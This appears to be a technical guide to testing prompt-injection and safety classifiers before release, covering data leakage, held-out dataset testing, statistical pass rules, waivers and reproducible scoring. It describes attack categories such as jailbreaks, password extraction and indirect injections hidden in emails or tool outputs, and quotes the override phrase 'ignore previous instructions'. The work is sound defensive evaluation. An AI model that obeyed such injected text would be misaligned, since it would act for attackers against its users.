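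Comparing a random split with a grouped split gives an estimate of how much near-copies inflate the result. Goehausen and Sousa train and test their detector once with each split, keeping everything else the same, and subtract the grouped-split F1 from the random-split F1. In an earlier version, the grouped split could give some parts of the data far more attacks than others, which also affected the difference in F1. The current version keeps the share of attacks similar in every part.

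This is a good design, but their paper does not report the size of the gap. Its headline F1 of 97.4% comes from the random split. Every prompt in the benchmark fits in a single chunk, so grouping by parent prompt changes nothing, and the comparison depends entirely on how many near-duplicates the search found. As Goehausen and Sousa say, if it found none, the grouped split is just another random split, and a gap of zero would be no evidence against leakage. A vendor that publishes the method for its own product should also publish the result and the number of clusters.

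Their paper offers another check that cannot find near-duplicates. It shuffles the labels, compares the existing predictions with them, and treats a chance-level score as confirmation of no leakage. But a classifier that had memorised every test item would also match shuffled labels only by chance. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026), the vendor's blog post, describes a stronger version that retrains the final stage of the detector on shuffled labels. That could expose a program that accidentally passes test labels into training, but it would still miss near-duplicates because shuffling gives each copy its own random label.

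### Testing on a source the classifier has never seen

Fomin measured how much difference an unfamiliar source makes. The benchmark has 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets (counting Mosscap and Gandalf as one), and 47% of the prompts are malicious. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and indirect injections, which hide instructions in an email or tool output that the model reads. Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained an activation probe on the other 16.

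With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. A random harmful prompt therefore scored below a random acceptable one about 9% of the time in leave-one-dataset-out testing, compared with 0.4% in cross-validation. AUROC fell by 8.0 percentage points with Gemma-3-27B, and by 15.4 and 16.5 points with two smaller Qwen models.

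Part of this fall may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes, because a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. Accuracy on single datasets avoids that problem, and it fell too. For six datasets with official test sets, Fomin compared probes that had trained on the same source with probes that had not. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little:

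| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |

The Enron dataset contains ordinary business emails, so a classifier's accuracy on it is one minus the false-positive rate. That rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A deployer who relied on the first figure would expect one false alarm in 125 emails and could get about one in six.

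Fomin attributes this to the probes partly learning to recognise datasets, the shortcut described in the previous section. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts. A simple classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

To look for such shortcuts inside the probe, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites hidden states as a large set of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The probe gives each feature a weight. Fomin retrained the probe without each dataset in turn and divided the new weight by the original one. The lowest of these ratios is the feature's retention:

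retention = lowest value of (weight without one dataset / weight with all datasets)

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe but 0.4 when one dataset is missing, its retention is at most 0.2. Fomin calls a feature dataset-dependent if its retention is below 0.5. By this definition, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were dataset-dependent for Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% were for Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

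These features do not account for the fall in performance, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Removing all 14 from the Llama probe changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for the loss. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on particular datasets did not help much either, and the best raised accuracy by only 0.7 points.

The choice of what counts as one source also affects the result. AdvBench and HarmBench are both datasets of plainly harmful requests. The probes caught 71.1% of these requests when Fomin held out one dataset at a time, but only 44.6% when Fomin held out both together, because training on one dataset had helped the probes catch requests from the other. For some models, Fomin also used leave-one-dataset-out scores to choose which layer to read, so the reported scores for those models are slightly optimistic.

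Constellation Network reports a smaller drop for Gate AI, from an F1 of 97.4% to 94.6% with each benchmark held out. Flagging everything scores 84.4% on this pool, so the drop removes about a fifth of the detector's advantage over that baseline. The company retrained only the final decision stage for this test, so the earlier stages may already have learned from the held-out benchmark. If they did, 94.6% would be too high.

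Leave-one-dataset-out testing takes a lot of compute for large classifiers, because 17 sources require 17 rounds of training. The scores also measure the training method rather than the shipped classifier, which is normally trained on all the sources. To measure the shipped classifier directly, a developer can keep at least one whole dataset out of its training and calibration, and mark that dataset as test data in the manifest.

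### What the prototype found

Behring's project, which also produced the *Manifest schema* document, applied the same kind of test to four public collections of direct prompt injections (attacks typed straight into the user's message). Each round held out one collection. The training data also included ordinary prompts from two chat datasets.

A ModernBERT language model with a small number of retrained weights flagged 93.4% of attacks in validation data from familiar sources, but 62.5% of attacks from held-out collections. A version that trained only a classifier on top of the unchanged language model fell from 84.9% to 64.1%. Retraining the whole model gave the lowest recall on the held-out collections, 55.8%. The held-out tests contain only attacks, so they give no false-positive rate. To measure false alarms on unfamiliar traffic, the developer must also hold out a benign source, as Fomin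 did with Enron.

Behring then tested the detectors on five datasets that differed from the training data in kind as well as source. They included indirect injections, jailbreak questions, and NotInject, a set of harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. Behring measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. The best detector scored 0.364, slightly below the score of about 0.374 expected from a random ranking, which is the share of attacks in the data (412 of 1,101).

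Some detectors ranked prompts worse than chance. Behring suggests that they had learned typical phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which are common in NotInject's harmless prompts and rare in real indirect attacks. This is plausible, but Behring did not check it against individual predictions. NotInject also supplies almost half of the harmless items, so the result shows how the detectors handle deliberately hard cases, not ordinary traffic.

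The thresholds did not carry over well either. Behring set each detector to wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless validation prompts. On the test data, the partly retrained ModernBERT wrongly flagged 11.5%, and a simpler classifier based on word and character frequencies wrongly flagged 6.7%. The ModernBERT version with an unchanged language model stayed at 1.0%, but it caught only 6.3% of the attacks. The false-positive rate on a calibration set from the training sources can therefore be very different from the rate on other data, even if no item appears in both sets.

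### Classifiers with undisclosed training data

A developer usually wants to compare a new classifier with existing products, but may not know what those products trained on. Fomin compared the Llama probe, tested on held-out datasets, with two guard models from Meta and with Llama-3.1-8B acting as a judge. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold to match the other system's false-positive rate on benign prompts. The table gives the share of attacks that each system caught:

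| System | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| Probe | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% | 0.4% |
| LlamaGuard | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| Probe | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama as judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% | 4.4% |
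| Probe | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% | 4.4% |

None of the three existing systems caught more than 37.3% of the indirect injections. The two guard models could not be run on a further test of attacks hidden in tool outputs, because their input format has no place for tool descriptions. In a separate test, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on which of four versions of its instructions it was given. With the version that caught 93%, it also flagged 18.9% of benign prompts.

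PromptGuard 2's perfect score on password extraction is suspect. Fomin does not report whether the detector's training data included those public prompts. The prompts also share a system prompt that instructs the model never to reveal a password. PromptGuard 2 received this text with each attack, so it may have flagged the system prompt rather than the attacks. Two other detectors in the study, from ProtectAI and deepset, also scored 100% on these prompts, although ProtectAI's caught only 8% of indirect injections.

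Behring's project records this kind of doubt with a contamination state for each classifier. *Reference-scorer audit* defines three:

- **Verified disjoint** means that someone has confirmed that the training data does not overlap with the project's sources. The word-frequency classifier has this state because Behring trained it within the project.
- **Suspected contamination** means that there is a known overlap with at least one source. Two versions of ProtectAI's detector have this state because the public description of their training data lists deepset and Lakera datasets that the project also uses.
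- **Vendor black box** means that the vendor has not disclosed the training data.

The project planned to give the third state to two commercial language models acting as judges, but dropped them when the estimated cost rose from $14 to $240. No classifier therefore received that state. The specification also added a fourth state for the ModernBERT classifiers. Behring controlled the data for their final training, but not the text used to train ModernBERT originally.

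"Suspected" is an odd name for a state that requires a known overlap. A developer who adopts the scheme could use "known overlap" for that state and keep "suspected" for cases with only circumstantial evidence, such as an unexpectedly high score on one public dataset.

The field needs an "unknown" option because an evaluator who can choose only "clean" or "contaminated" often has to guess. Most will have no proof of contamination and will choose "clean", so a vendor that discloses nothing will look better than one that publishes a list of its training datasets. ProtectAI's detectors got their warning only because their public description was detailed enough to reveal the overlap.

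A poor result is still informative when whether the test data leaked is unknown, because leakage normally raises scores. The two ProtectAI versions had AUROCs of 0.440 and 0.402 on Behring's five unfamiliar datasets, below the 0.5 expected from chance, and hidden overlap is unlikely to explain that. A high score needs more support, which the evaluator can get by writing new prompts after the vendor releases the classifier and testing that fixed version on them. That version cannot have been trained on the new prompts, but the evaluator still needs to check them for near-copies of old ones.

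## Fixing the pass rule before the test is run

A clean split gives the developer one good measurement of the classifier. The developer can still spoil it by deciding what counts as a pass after seeing the result, so the work follows a fixed order:

1. Choose the metrics and limits from what the product needs.
2. Set the classifier's threshold on the calibration items.
3. Write the rule in a file, with the hashes of the classifier and the split manifest, and date it.
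4. Run the classifier on the test items once.
5. Record the verdict, even if it is a fail.

Anyone can type an earlier date into a file, so the date needs outside evidence. The developer can send the file's hash to a customer or an auditor before the test and later use that record to prove that the rule already existed.

The rule also has to define an invalid run, or a developer who dislikes a result can call the run faulty and repeat it. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) describes a separate examiner program that tests successive versions of a small language model on predicting what short programs print. The examiner marks a verdict invalid if the loaded model's hash differs from the declared hash. This condition depends on the files, not the score, so nobody can invoke it just because the score is low.

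This is the rule for an invented classifier:

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Recall | The one-sided 95% lower bound is at least 92% |
| False-positive rate | The one-sided 95% upper bound is at most 1% |
| Test items | 600 harmful and 3,000 acceptable prompts, listed in the split manifest |
| Threshold | 0.71, set on calibration prompts |
| Attempts | One |
| Invalid run | Only if a hash is wrong or the program stops before scoring every item |

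### Setting the threshold

The developer runs the classifier on, say, 5,000 acceptable calibration prompts and sorts them by score. A threshold at the 30th highest score flags 30 of them, or 0.6%. The developer then checks recall on the harmful calibration prompts. If recall is too low, no threshold will meet both limits, and the classifier needs more work.

The target false-positive rate is 0.6% because a threshold that only just meets the 1% limit would nearly always fail the test. With a true rate of 1%, the classifier should raise about 30 false alarms in 3,000 test prompts, but the rule allows at most 20, for reasons explained below. The classifier would raise 20 or fewer about 3% of the time with a true rate of 1%, 73% of the time with 0.6%, and 92% of the time with 0.5%. Setting the threshold to achieve a rate below 1% reduces recall somewhat.

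These odds assume that the calibration prompts resemble the test prompts, which they did not for Behring's detectors. A threshold can also drift after a model update.

Some products return no score. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guardrails using only their flag-or-pass decisions, partly because services such as Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail do not expose scores. A deployer of such a service can still fix its version and settings and test its decisions. Kang and colleagues also doubt that guard models' token probabilities are calibrated. If they were, 80% of the items scored 0.8 would be harmful. A threshold doesn't require calibration, as long as harmful items tend to score higher than acceptable ones.

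### Testing a bound instead of the measured rate

Suppose the invented classifier misses 33 of the 600 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 18 of the 3,000 acceptable ones. Its measured recall is 94.5% and its measured false-positive rate is 0.6%. Another sample of prompts would have given slightly different figures, so the gate has to allow for chance. If the gate only required a measured recall of 92% on 600 prompts, a classifier with a true recall just under 92% would still pass about half the time.

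The exact binomial bound, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, deals with this. For k errors in n items, the upper bound on the true error rate is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true rate is p. At any true rate above the bound, a result this good would happen less than 5% of the time. There is no need to solve the equation by hand, because the spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k) gives the answer.

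With 33 misses in 600, p is 7.3%, so the lower bound on recall is 92.7%. With 18 false alarms in 3,000, p is 0.89%.

| | Measured | 95% bound | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 94.5% | 92.7% | At least 92% | Pass |
| False-positive rate | 0.60% | 0.89% | At most 1% | Pass |

The classifier passes, and it would have passed with up to 36 misses and 20 false alarms. In practice, the rule requires a measured recall of at least 94% and a measured false-positive rate of at most 0.67%. Having two limits doesn't increase the risk of a wrong pass, because a classifier whose true rate breaks either limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the check on that limit.

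This caution means that good classifiers sometimes fail. A classifier with a true recall of 93% is within the limit, but it would pass the recall test only about 19% of the time with 600 harmful prompts. With 6,000 prompts, it would pass about 90% of the time. Even the invented classifier would pass both tests on a new sample of the same size only a little over half the time, if its true rates equal the measured ones. So if an outside reviewer repeats the test on new prompts and the classifier fails, that does not show that the original result was wrong.

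*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that applies the same idea to each new version of a model a developer submits. The system computes a confidence interval and returns "true", "false" or, if the interval includes the limit, "unknown". The user decides in advance whether "unknown" counts as a pass. For rules that set a minimum quality, most users of the system counted it as a pass because they only wanted to catch obviously bad models. A safety gate should count it as a fail, since the developer is claiming that the classifier meets the limit.

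The exact bound also assumes that the test items are independent, but prompts built from the same template are not. Schröder's first exam had 889 programs from only 25 templates. The third round of training improved all four models in the experiment when each program was counted separately. An analysis that allowed for the shared templates supported an improvement in only one or two of them, depending on the test. If the 600 harmful prompts came from 25 jailbreak templates, the 92.7% bound would be too optimistic. The developer can use the group identifiers in the split manifest to compute a bound that allows for shared templates.

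### Small categories

Suppose 40 of the 600 harmful prompts concern self-harm and the classifier catches all of them. With no errors, the equation simplifies to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Prompts, with none missed | Upper 95% bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A classifier with a perfect score on 40 prompts could therefore still miss one self-harm prompt in 14. Showing that its miss rate is below 1% takes 299 prompts with no misses, or 473 with one miss.

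A developer who can't collect that many prompts can set a simpler rule, such as at most one miss in 40. This rule reliably catches only very poor classifiers, since one that misses 5% of self-harm prompts would still pass about 40% of the time. The record should give the bound on the miss rate next to any perfect score, so that a deployer doesn't read "40 out of 40" as proof that the category is safe.

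### Failures that an average cannot offset

A classifier that catches 99% of harmful prompts in nine equally large categories and 40% in a tenth has an average recall of 93.1%. If the tenth category is child exploitation, few companies would want to ship it. A hard gate is a requirement that good results elsewhere can't offset. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Object Validation*, a July 2026 paper on releases made of several connected files, writes the idea as

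Accept(G) = (g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₖ) ∧ (q(G) ≥ θ)

G is the release decision. Each g is a hard gate, equal to 1 if the release passes it and 0 if it doesn't. The symbol ∧ means "and", q is an overall quality score, and θ is the minimum q required for release. A single failed gate blocks the release, however high q is.

For a safety classifier, the hard gates would include the bounds on recall and the false-positive rate, minimum results for the most serious categories, and matching hashes. The quality score can cover things the developer is willing to trade against each other, such as speed and average F1. Each hard gate adds a chance of failing a good classifier, which is a reason not to make everything a hard gate. A classifier with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent gates passes all ten only about 60% of the time.

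Liu's main example is an agent system that writes research reports. In one release, the evidence ledger supported a score of 60 and a failed certificate, while the report listed 100 points and the top grade. Every automated check had passed. The checks tested whether each file was valid, but nothing effectively compared the report's score with the ledger. The programs that generated and validated the release also shared code and assumptions, so a single error could affect both.

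Liu's remedy is to have a separate program recompute the verdict. In a ship-gate record, that program would read the classifier's raw outputs, the labels, the split manifest and the pass rule. It would count the errors, compute the bounds and compare its verdict with the recorded one. It can share general file-reading software with the original program, but not the code that scores items or decides the outcome. This would catch a report with a wrong number or a script that always prints "pass".

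A recount would not catch a misunderstanding shared by both programs, which is likely if the same person wrote them. Liu acknowledges this and says that involving a second author or an outside operator gives stronger evidence. The full scheme has not been tested against simpler checks, and all three systems in the paper come from Liu's own research program. Still, recounting 3,600 decisions takes little enough work to be worth doing.

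### Comparing a new version with the old one

A fixed minimum allows a new version to be worse than the one it replaces. Kang and colleagues tested four generations of Meta's Llama Guard on prompts that they generated from published safety policies. On Instagram's policy, the average F1 over 23 risk categories rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth. F1 for hate speech, however, slipped from 0.777 to 0.734 between the third and fourth versions. A drop that small could be chance if the category has only a few hundred prompts, but recall changed much more in some other domains:

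| Llama Guard version | Messaging platforms | GDPR (EU data-protection law) | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.9% | 9.8% | 46.7% |
| 2 | 36.3% | 60.2% | 86.2% |
| 3 (8B) | 49.4% | 24.5% | 69.8% |
| 4 | 54.8% | 3.4% | 75.9% |

Version 4 of Meta's model is the best of the four versions on messaging platforms but almost useless for detecting GDPR violations, most of which version 2 caught. The cause may be a change in the policy Meta trained the model to apply rather than a drop in ability. Either way, a deployer who relied on version 2 for privacy would lose that protection by upgrading, and an average over all domains could hide the loss.

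A no-regression rule limits how much worse the new version may be in each category. The developer runs both versions on the same prompts and looks at those where they disagree. Suppose a category has 200 harmful prompts, of which 12 are caught only by the old version and 4 only by the new one. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this bad for the new version would happen about 4% of the time, so the regression is probably real.

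A rule that blocks only proven regressions is weak in small categories, where few regressions can be proven. A stricter rule requires a non-inferiority test, in which the developer must show that the new version is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. To show with 95% confidence that recall has fallen by less than two points, the developer needs 149 harmful prompts with no new misses. A sensible compromise is to apply the stricter rule to the few categories that matter most and the weaker rule to the rest.

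Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, studied AI agents that repeatedly revise their own prompts and tools, with a gate that determines whether each revision is kept. When the gate accepted any revision that raised the validation score, on average 45.59% of the accepted revisions made the agent worse. With the paper's own gate, the figure was 2.78%.

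Their gate uses a non-inferiority margin and a running total of evidence, which rises or falls after each test item. It accepts a revision only once the total reaches a level set from an error budget for the whole series of revisions. It also requires more evidence from items that earlier rounds have already used. The user chooses the size of this correction, and the statistical guarantee holds only if it is large enough. The experiments covered question answering and programming, so the percentages may not carry over to safety classifiers, but the weakness of accepting any gain probably does. Schröder used a gate that accepts any gain during training and reports that it "filtered nothing". It accepted all twelve candidates, including three whose gains were not statistically significant.

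### Shipping a classifier that failed

A company may have a good reason to ship a classifier that failed its gate, such as when the version in use is worse. A waiver is the written decision to do this. Even with a waiver, the verdict stays in the record as a fail.

Liu's rules for human approval are a useful starting point. An approval names one version of one file by its hash, along with the type of decision, the approver's role and the time, and nobody may reuse it for another file or another risk. A person may accept a risk for a specific release if the policy allows it, but may not excuse a broken signature or false evidence. A waiver for a classifier also has to explain the failure and its consequences. Here is one for another invented classifier, which missed 40 of the 600 harmful prompts:

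| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Failed requirement | Recall: the lower bound is 91.4%, and the limit is 92% |
| Classifier | Hash of the weights, policy version 3, threshold 0.71 |
| Reason for shipping | The version in use missed 71 of the same prompts |
| Possible consequence | Up to 86 in every 1,000 harmful prompts get through; the rule allows 80 |
| Extra safeguard | An output guard checks every answer |
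| Scope | The English-language product only |
| Approver | The head of trust and safety, who does not manage the classifier team |
| End date | 30 days after release, or earlier if a new version passes |

A waiver needs an end date, because otherwise it would replace the limit. If a team keeps waiving the same requirement, it should either fix the classifier or openly change the rule for later releases. Some failures should never be waived. If test items leaked into training or the hashes don't match, nobody knows how well the classifier works, so the approver can't tell what risk they are accepting.

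### Using the test set more than once

The invented rule allows one attempt, but developers rarely give up after a fail. They fix the classifier and want to test it again. Suppose ten candidates all fall just short of the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing wrongly. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one wrong pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Real candidates are often variants of one model tested on the same prompts, so they tend to pass or fail together and the probability is lower. If the developer planned all ten tests in advance, the simplest correction is to divide the 5% by ten and require 99.5% bounds. The invented classifier would then fail, because its 33 misses give a recall bound of 91.6% and its 18 false alarms give a false-positive bound of 1.07%. The same counts can pass as a first attempt but fail as the best of ten, so the record has to list every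 attempt.

That correction is not enough if the developer uses each result to design the next candidate. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 test items, each with 10,000 numerical features and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They selected features that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, built a classifier from 500 of them, and measured it on the same test items. Its measured accuracy was over 63%. A 95% lower bound would have been only about one point below that, so it would not have revealed the error.

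Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, puts a program between the developer and the test set. For each candidate, the program compares the results on the training and test sets. If the gap is within a limit, which the program varies randomly, the developer gets only the training result. Otherwise, the developer gets the test result with random noise added. The program stops returning results after it has given a fixed number of these noisy test results. In the random-label experiment, this kept the reported accuracy within about four points of the true accuracy.

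The formal guarantee requires a very large test set. For ten candidates, with every answer within five points of the truth at 95% confidence, the paper's formula requires about 4 million test items even with the smallest budget. Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 items and looser settings. A developer who copies those settings gets a sensible precaution without the guarantee. The added noise is also a problem for a release gate that depends on differences of less than a point.

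Renggli and colleagues restrict what the developer learns. These are the numbers of labelled items they need to measure accuracy to within one point with 99.99% reliability:

| Use of the test set | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| One model | 46,000 |
| 32 models, with the results hidden from the developer | 63,000 |
| 32 models, with pass or fail announced after each | 157,000 |

Telling the developer each result requires a larger test set, because 32 pass-or-fail results can form 2³² different sequences, and the developer might build a different model after each one. The sample-size calculation has to cover them all. The system counts how often the developer has used a test set and raises an alarm when the set needs replacing.

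They also offer a compromise that suits a release gate well. The developer learns of each fail, but the test set is retired after the first pass. While the set is in use, the only possible history of results is a series of fails, so 63,000 labels are still enough. The drawback is that every successful release needs a new test set.

These figures are for very strict settings. By the same formula, announcing ten results to within five points at 95% confidence takes about 2,000 labels, far fewer than Thresholdout's guarantee requires. Since recall is accuracy on harmful prompts alone, a developer would need about 2,000 harmful prompts and as many acceptable ones. Renggli and colleagues' method can also save labels when a new model mostly agrees with the old one. If the two differ on at most 10% of items, only the disagreements need labels, about 2,200 for each new model at the strict settings.

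Their estimate of labeling time is less convincing for safety data. They assume two seconds per label, so that a few engineers could label a month's supply in a day, but borderline safety prompts need several annotators and sometimes an adjudicator. At one minute each, 63,000 labels would take more than 1,000 hours. Most developers will have to accept wider bounds, fewer attempts, or both.

Schröder's experiment illustrates why a fresh test set is worth the effort. Schröder used the same exam for four series of experiments and wrote down the pass criterion before the last series, in which all four models met it. On 2,340 new programs, training had improved average accuracy from 8.3% to 16.7%, but almost none of the gain came in the first round, and the models no longer met the criterion that every round must bring an improvement. The main reason was that the original exam contained only programs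 that the starting model had got wrong when the exam was put together. This made the first round look better than it was, and writing down the criterion in advance could not correct for it.

### Optimising to the gate

A fixed gate may lead teams to work on passing it instead of making a safer classifier. Renggli and colleagues accept that a developer who sees the results can adapt the next model to them. Some of this adaptation is welcome, since a team that passes by catching more kinds of harmful prompts has improved its classifier, but it is a problem if the team learns the particular test items or neglects whatever the rule doesn't measure.

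Keeping the test items from the developers helps with the first of these problems. Renggli and colleagues separate the team that supplies the test set from the team that builds the model, and give the developers the old set to use in development once it is replaced. Schröder's examiner returns only totals, never individual items or grades. But the same people ran the examiner and the training program, and they had already published the first exam, so the separation relied on the training program never opening the file. Secrecy also makes debugging harder. A team that learns only that it failed needs its own development set of similar prompts to find out why.

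New test items from the same sources won't reveal whether a team has neglected what the pass rule leaves out. Suppose the rule covers only English prompts, and a team gains one point of English recall by giving up ten points in Hindi. The classifier will still pass every new English test set. To catch this, someone outside the team can choose a few languages, sources or attack types that the rule omits and test the classifier on them without telling the team in advance. The results go into the record and can lead to a stricter rule for the next release. They should not change the decision on the current release, because a developer who can add requirements after the test can also remove them.

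## Writing a recipe that reproduces the reported numbers

The record also needs a reproduction recipe, because a dated pass rule doesn't prove that the counts in the results table are right. The recipe is a list of commands that lets someone else get the same counts from the same data and classifier. For the invented classifier in the earlier example, those counts are 33 missed prompts out of 600 harmful ones and 18 wrongly flagged prompts out of 3,000 acceptable ones.

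### From an empty machine to the final table

The recipe should start from a computer that has none of the developer's files. Otherwise it may work only because of a library or a data file that happens to be on the developer's own machine. A short version, with invented names and scripts, might be:

```
set -e
git clone <code repository> gate && cd gate
git checkout 4be91c2
hf download example/classifier --revision 91d0e7a --local-dir weights
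hf download example/gate-test --repo-type dataset --revision c35f018 --local-dir data
sha256sum --check ../record/SHA256SUMS
pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.txt
python predict.py --config gate.yaml --out predictions.csv
sha256sum predictions.csv
python score.py predictions.csv data/labels.csv --out results.csv
python compare.py predictions.csv ../record/predictions.csv
```

The first line stops the run at any error; without it, the computer would report a wrong hash and carry on. The next four lines fetch the code, the weights and the test data at fixed commits. The sixth checks each file against a list of hashes from the ship-gate record, not from the download server. The seventh installs exact library versions and rejects any library file whose hash differs from the listed one. The recipe also has to state the operating system, the Python version and the type of graphics card.

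The prediction script writes one row for each test item and never opens the labels. The developer hashes the output before scoring it, so that nobody can later correct a wrong prediction without changing the hash. *CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order for systems that route questions between small and large language models, freezing and hashing the log of a run before any program compares it with the right answers.

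The last line needs a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a successful reproduction. A different graphics card may change a score slightly, which affects the decision only for prompts that score close to the threshold of 0.71. If four prompts score between 0.709 and 0.711, the developer can list them in advance as prompts whose decisions may change.

A tolerance in percentage points is riskier. One point of recall on 600 prompts is six prompts, and six more misses would raise the total from 33 to 39, above the 36 that the pass rule allows. The reproduction would count as a success despite reversing the verdict. Totals can also match by accident if five prompts change from caught to missed and five others change from missed to caught. A better tolerance requires that every score be within 0.001 of the original, that decisions change only on the listed prompts, and that the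 verdict stay the same.

### Settings that change the score but not the name

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks of all kinds. They found that 89% use a fixed set of test items. Even with fixed items, scores often vary with the random seed, the wording of the prompt or the version of the evaluator, and a reader who doesn't know about these sources of variation can't easily tell an improvement from noise. Most of the benchmarks (94%) acknowledge some uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise reading the counts as trends.

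For locking and versioning, they recommend replacing a label such as "GPT-4" with details that identify one configuration. For the model, these are the API endpoint, access date, checksums of the weights, quantization method (how the weights are rounded to save memory) and inference settings. They also ask for every random seed and exact copies of the system prompts, scoring rubrics and any written principles used in the test. If a language model does the judging, its version belongs on the list too.

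AI developers give similar advice. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) starts from the principle that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the journalist Ryan reports that the company recommends documenting test configurations so that others can reproduce the results. The company also warns, according to Ryan, that small design choices, such as the order of the answer options, can change a result.

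For a safety classifier, the first choices to record concern the input text. A guard model takes its input in a fixed template that marks who wrote the text and often lists the forbidden categories. If the evaluator leaves out the template or marks a chatbot's answer as a user's message, the input will differ from what the model was trained on. The record should include the template file and one complete input exactly as the model received it, including spaces and line breaks. If the model reads a written policy, the record should also include the policy's full text.

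Truncation matters because every model has a maximum input length. Suppose a classifier reads 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and a prompt has 2,000, with the harmful request at the end. If the software keeps only the first 512 tokens, the classifier never sees the request. Splitting the prompt into four chunks and using the highest score preserves the request but gives the classifier four chances to raise a false alarm. A long policy makes truncation more likely because it takes up space in the same input. The developer should record the method and how many test items it shortened.

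Numerical precision affects how finely software can distinguish scores. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which many language models use, can represent 0.7070 and 0.7109 but nothing in between. If the threshold is 0.71, a score of 0.7095 falls below it in a more precise format, but bfloat16 rounds the score up to 0.7109 and the classifier flags the prompt. Rounding the weights can cause larger changes, because the errors build up through the model's layers.

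The same weights can also give different scores in different inference software. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in another order can change the sum, and two programs may use different orders. A single program may also change the order when it processes prompts in larger batches. For a classifier behind an API, the evaluator can't control which version of the software runs, and the provider may update it without changing the classifier's name. With the access date, a reader can at least see which period the result describes.

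The random seed matters if the model picks its answer by chance. Suppose a guard model gives the word "unsafe" a probability of 60% and "safe" 40%. It flags the prompt every time if the software takes the likelier word, but only 60% of the time if the software draws one word at random using those probabilities. With five draws and a majority vote, it flags the prompt 68% of the time. Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable, but that result may still be due to luck. Anthropic advises engineers testing AI agents to run several trials of each task because outputs vary. A release gate can do the same if its pass rule specifies the number of trials and how to combine their results.

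The threshold is of little use unless the record also describes how the software calculates the score. Suppose a guard model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60, "safe" 0.20 and all other words together 0.20. One evaluator uses 0.60 as the score. Another divides 0.60 by the combined probability of the two valid answers, 0.80, and gets 0.75. With a threshold of 0.71, only the second evaluator flags the prompt.

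### Outputs that the software cannot read

A guard model that writes its verdict sometimes writes something else, such as an apology, an empty line or half a sentence. The scoring program has to do something with these outputs. Here are an invented model's outputs on 200 harmful and 800 acceptable prompts:

| | "Unsafe" | "Safe" | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 170 | 18 | 12 |
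| Acceptable prompts | 8 | 776 | 16 |

The results depend on how the program treats the last column:

| Treatment of unreadable outputs | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as flagged | 182 of 200, or 91.0% | 24 of 800, or 3.0% |
| Count as passed | 170 of 200, or 85.0% | 8 of 800, or 1.0% |
| Leave out | 170 of 188, or 90.4% | 8 of 784, or 1.0% |

A deployed product has to either block each prompt or let it through, so the test should handle unreadable verdicts the same way the product does. The first row is right if the product blocks prompts whose verdicts it can't read, and the second is right if it lets them through. Leaving these prompts out seems to give the best classifier, with nearly the recall of the first row and the false-positive rate of the second, but no deployed product can work that way.

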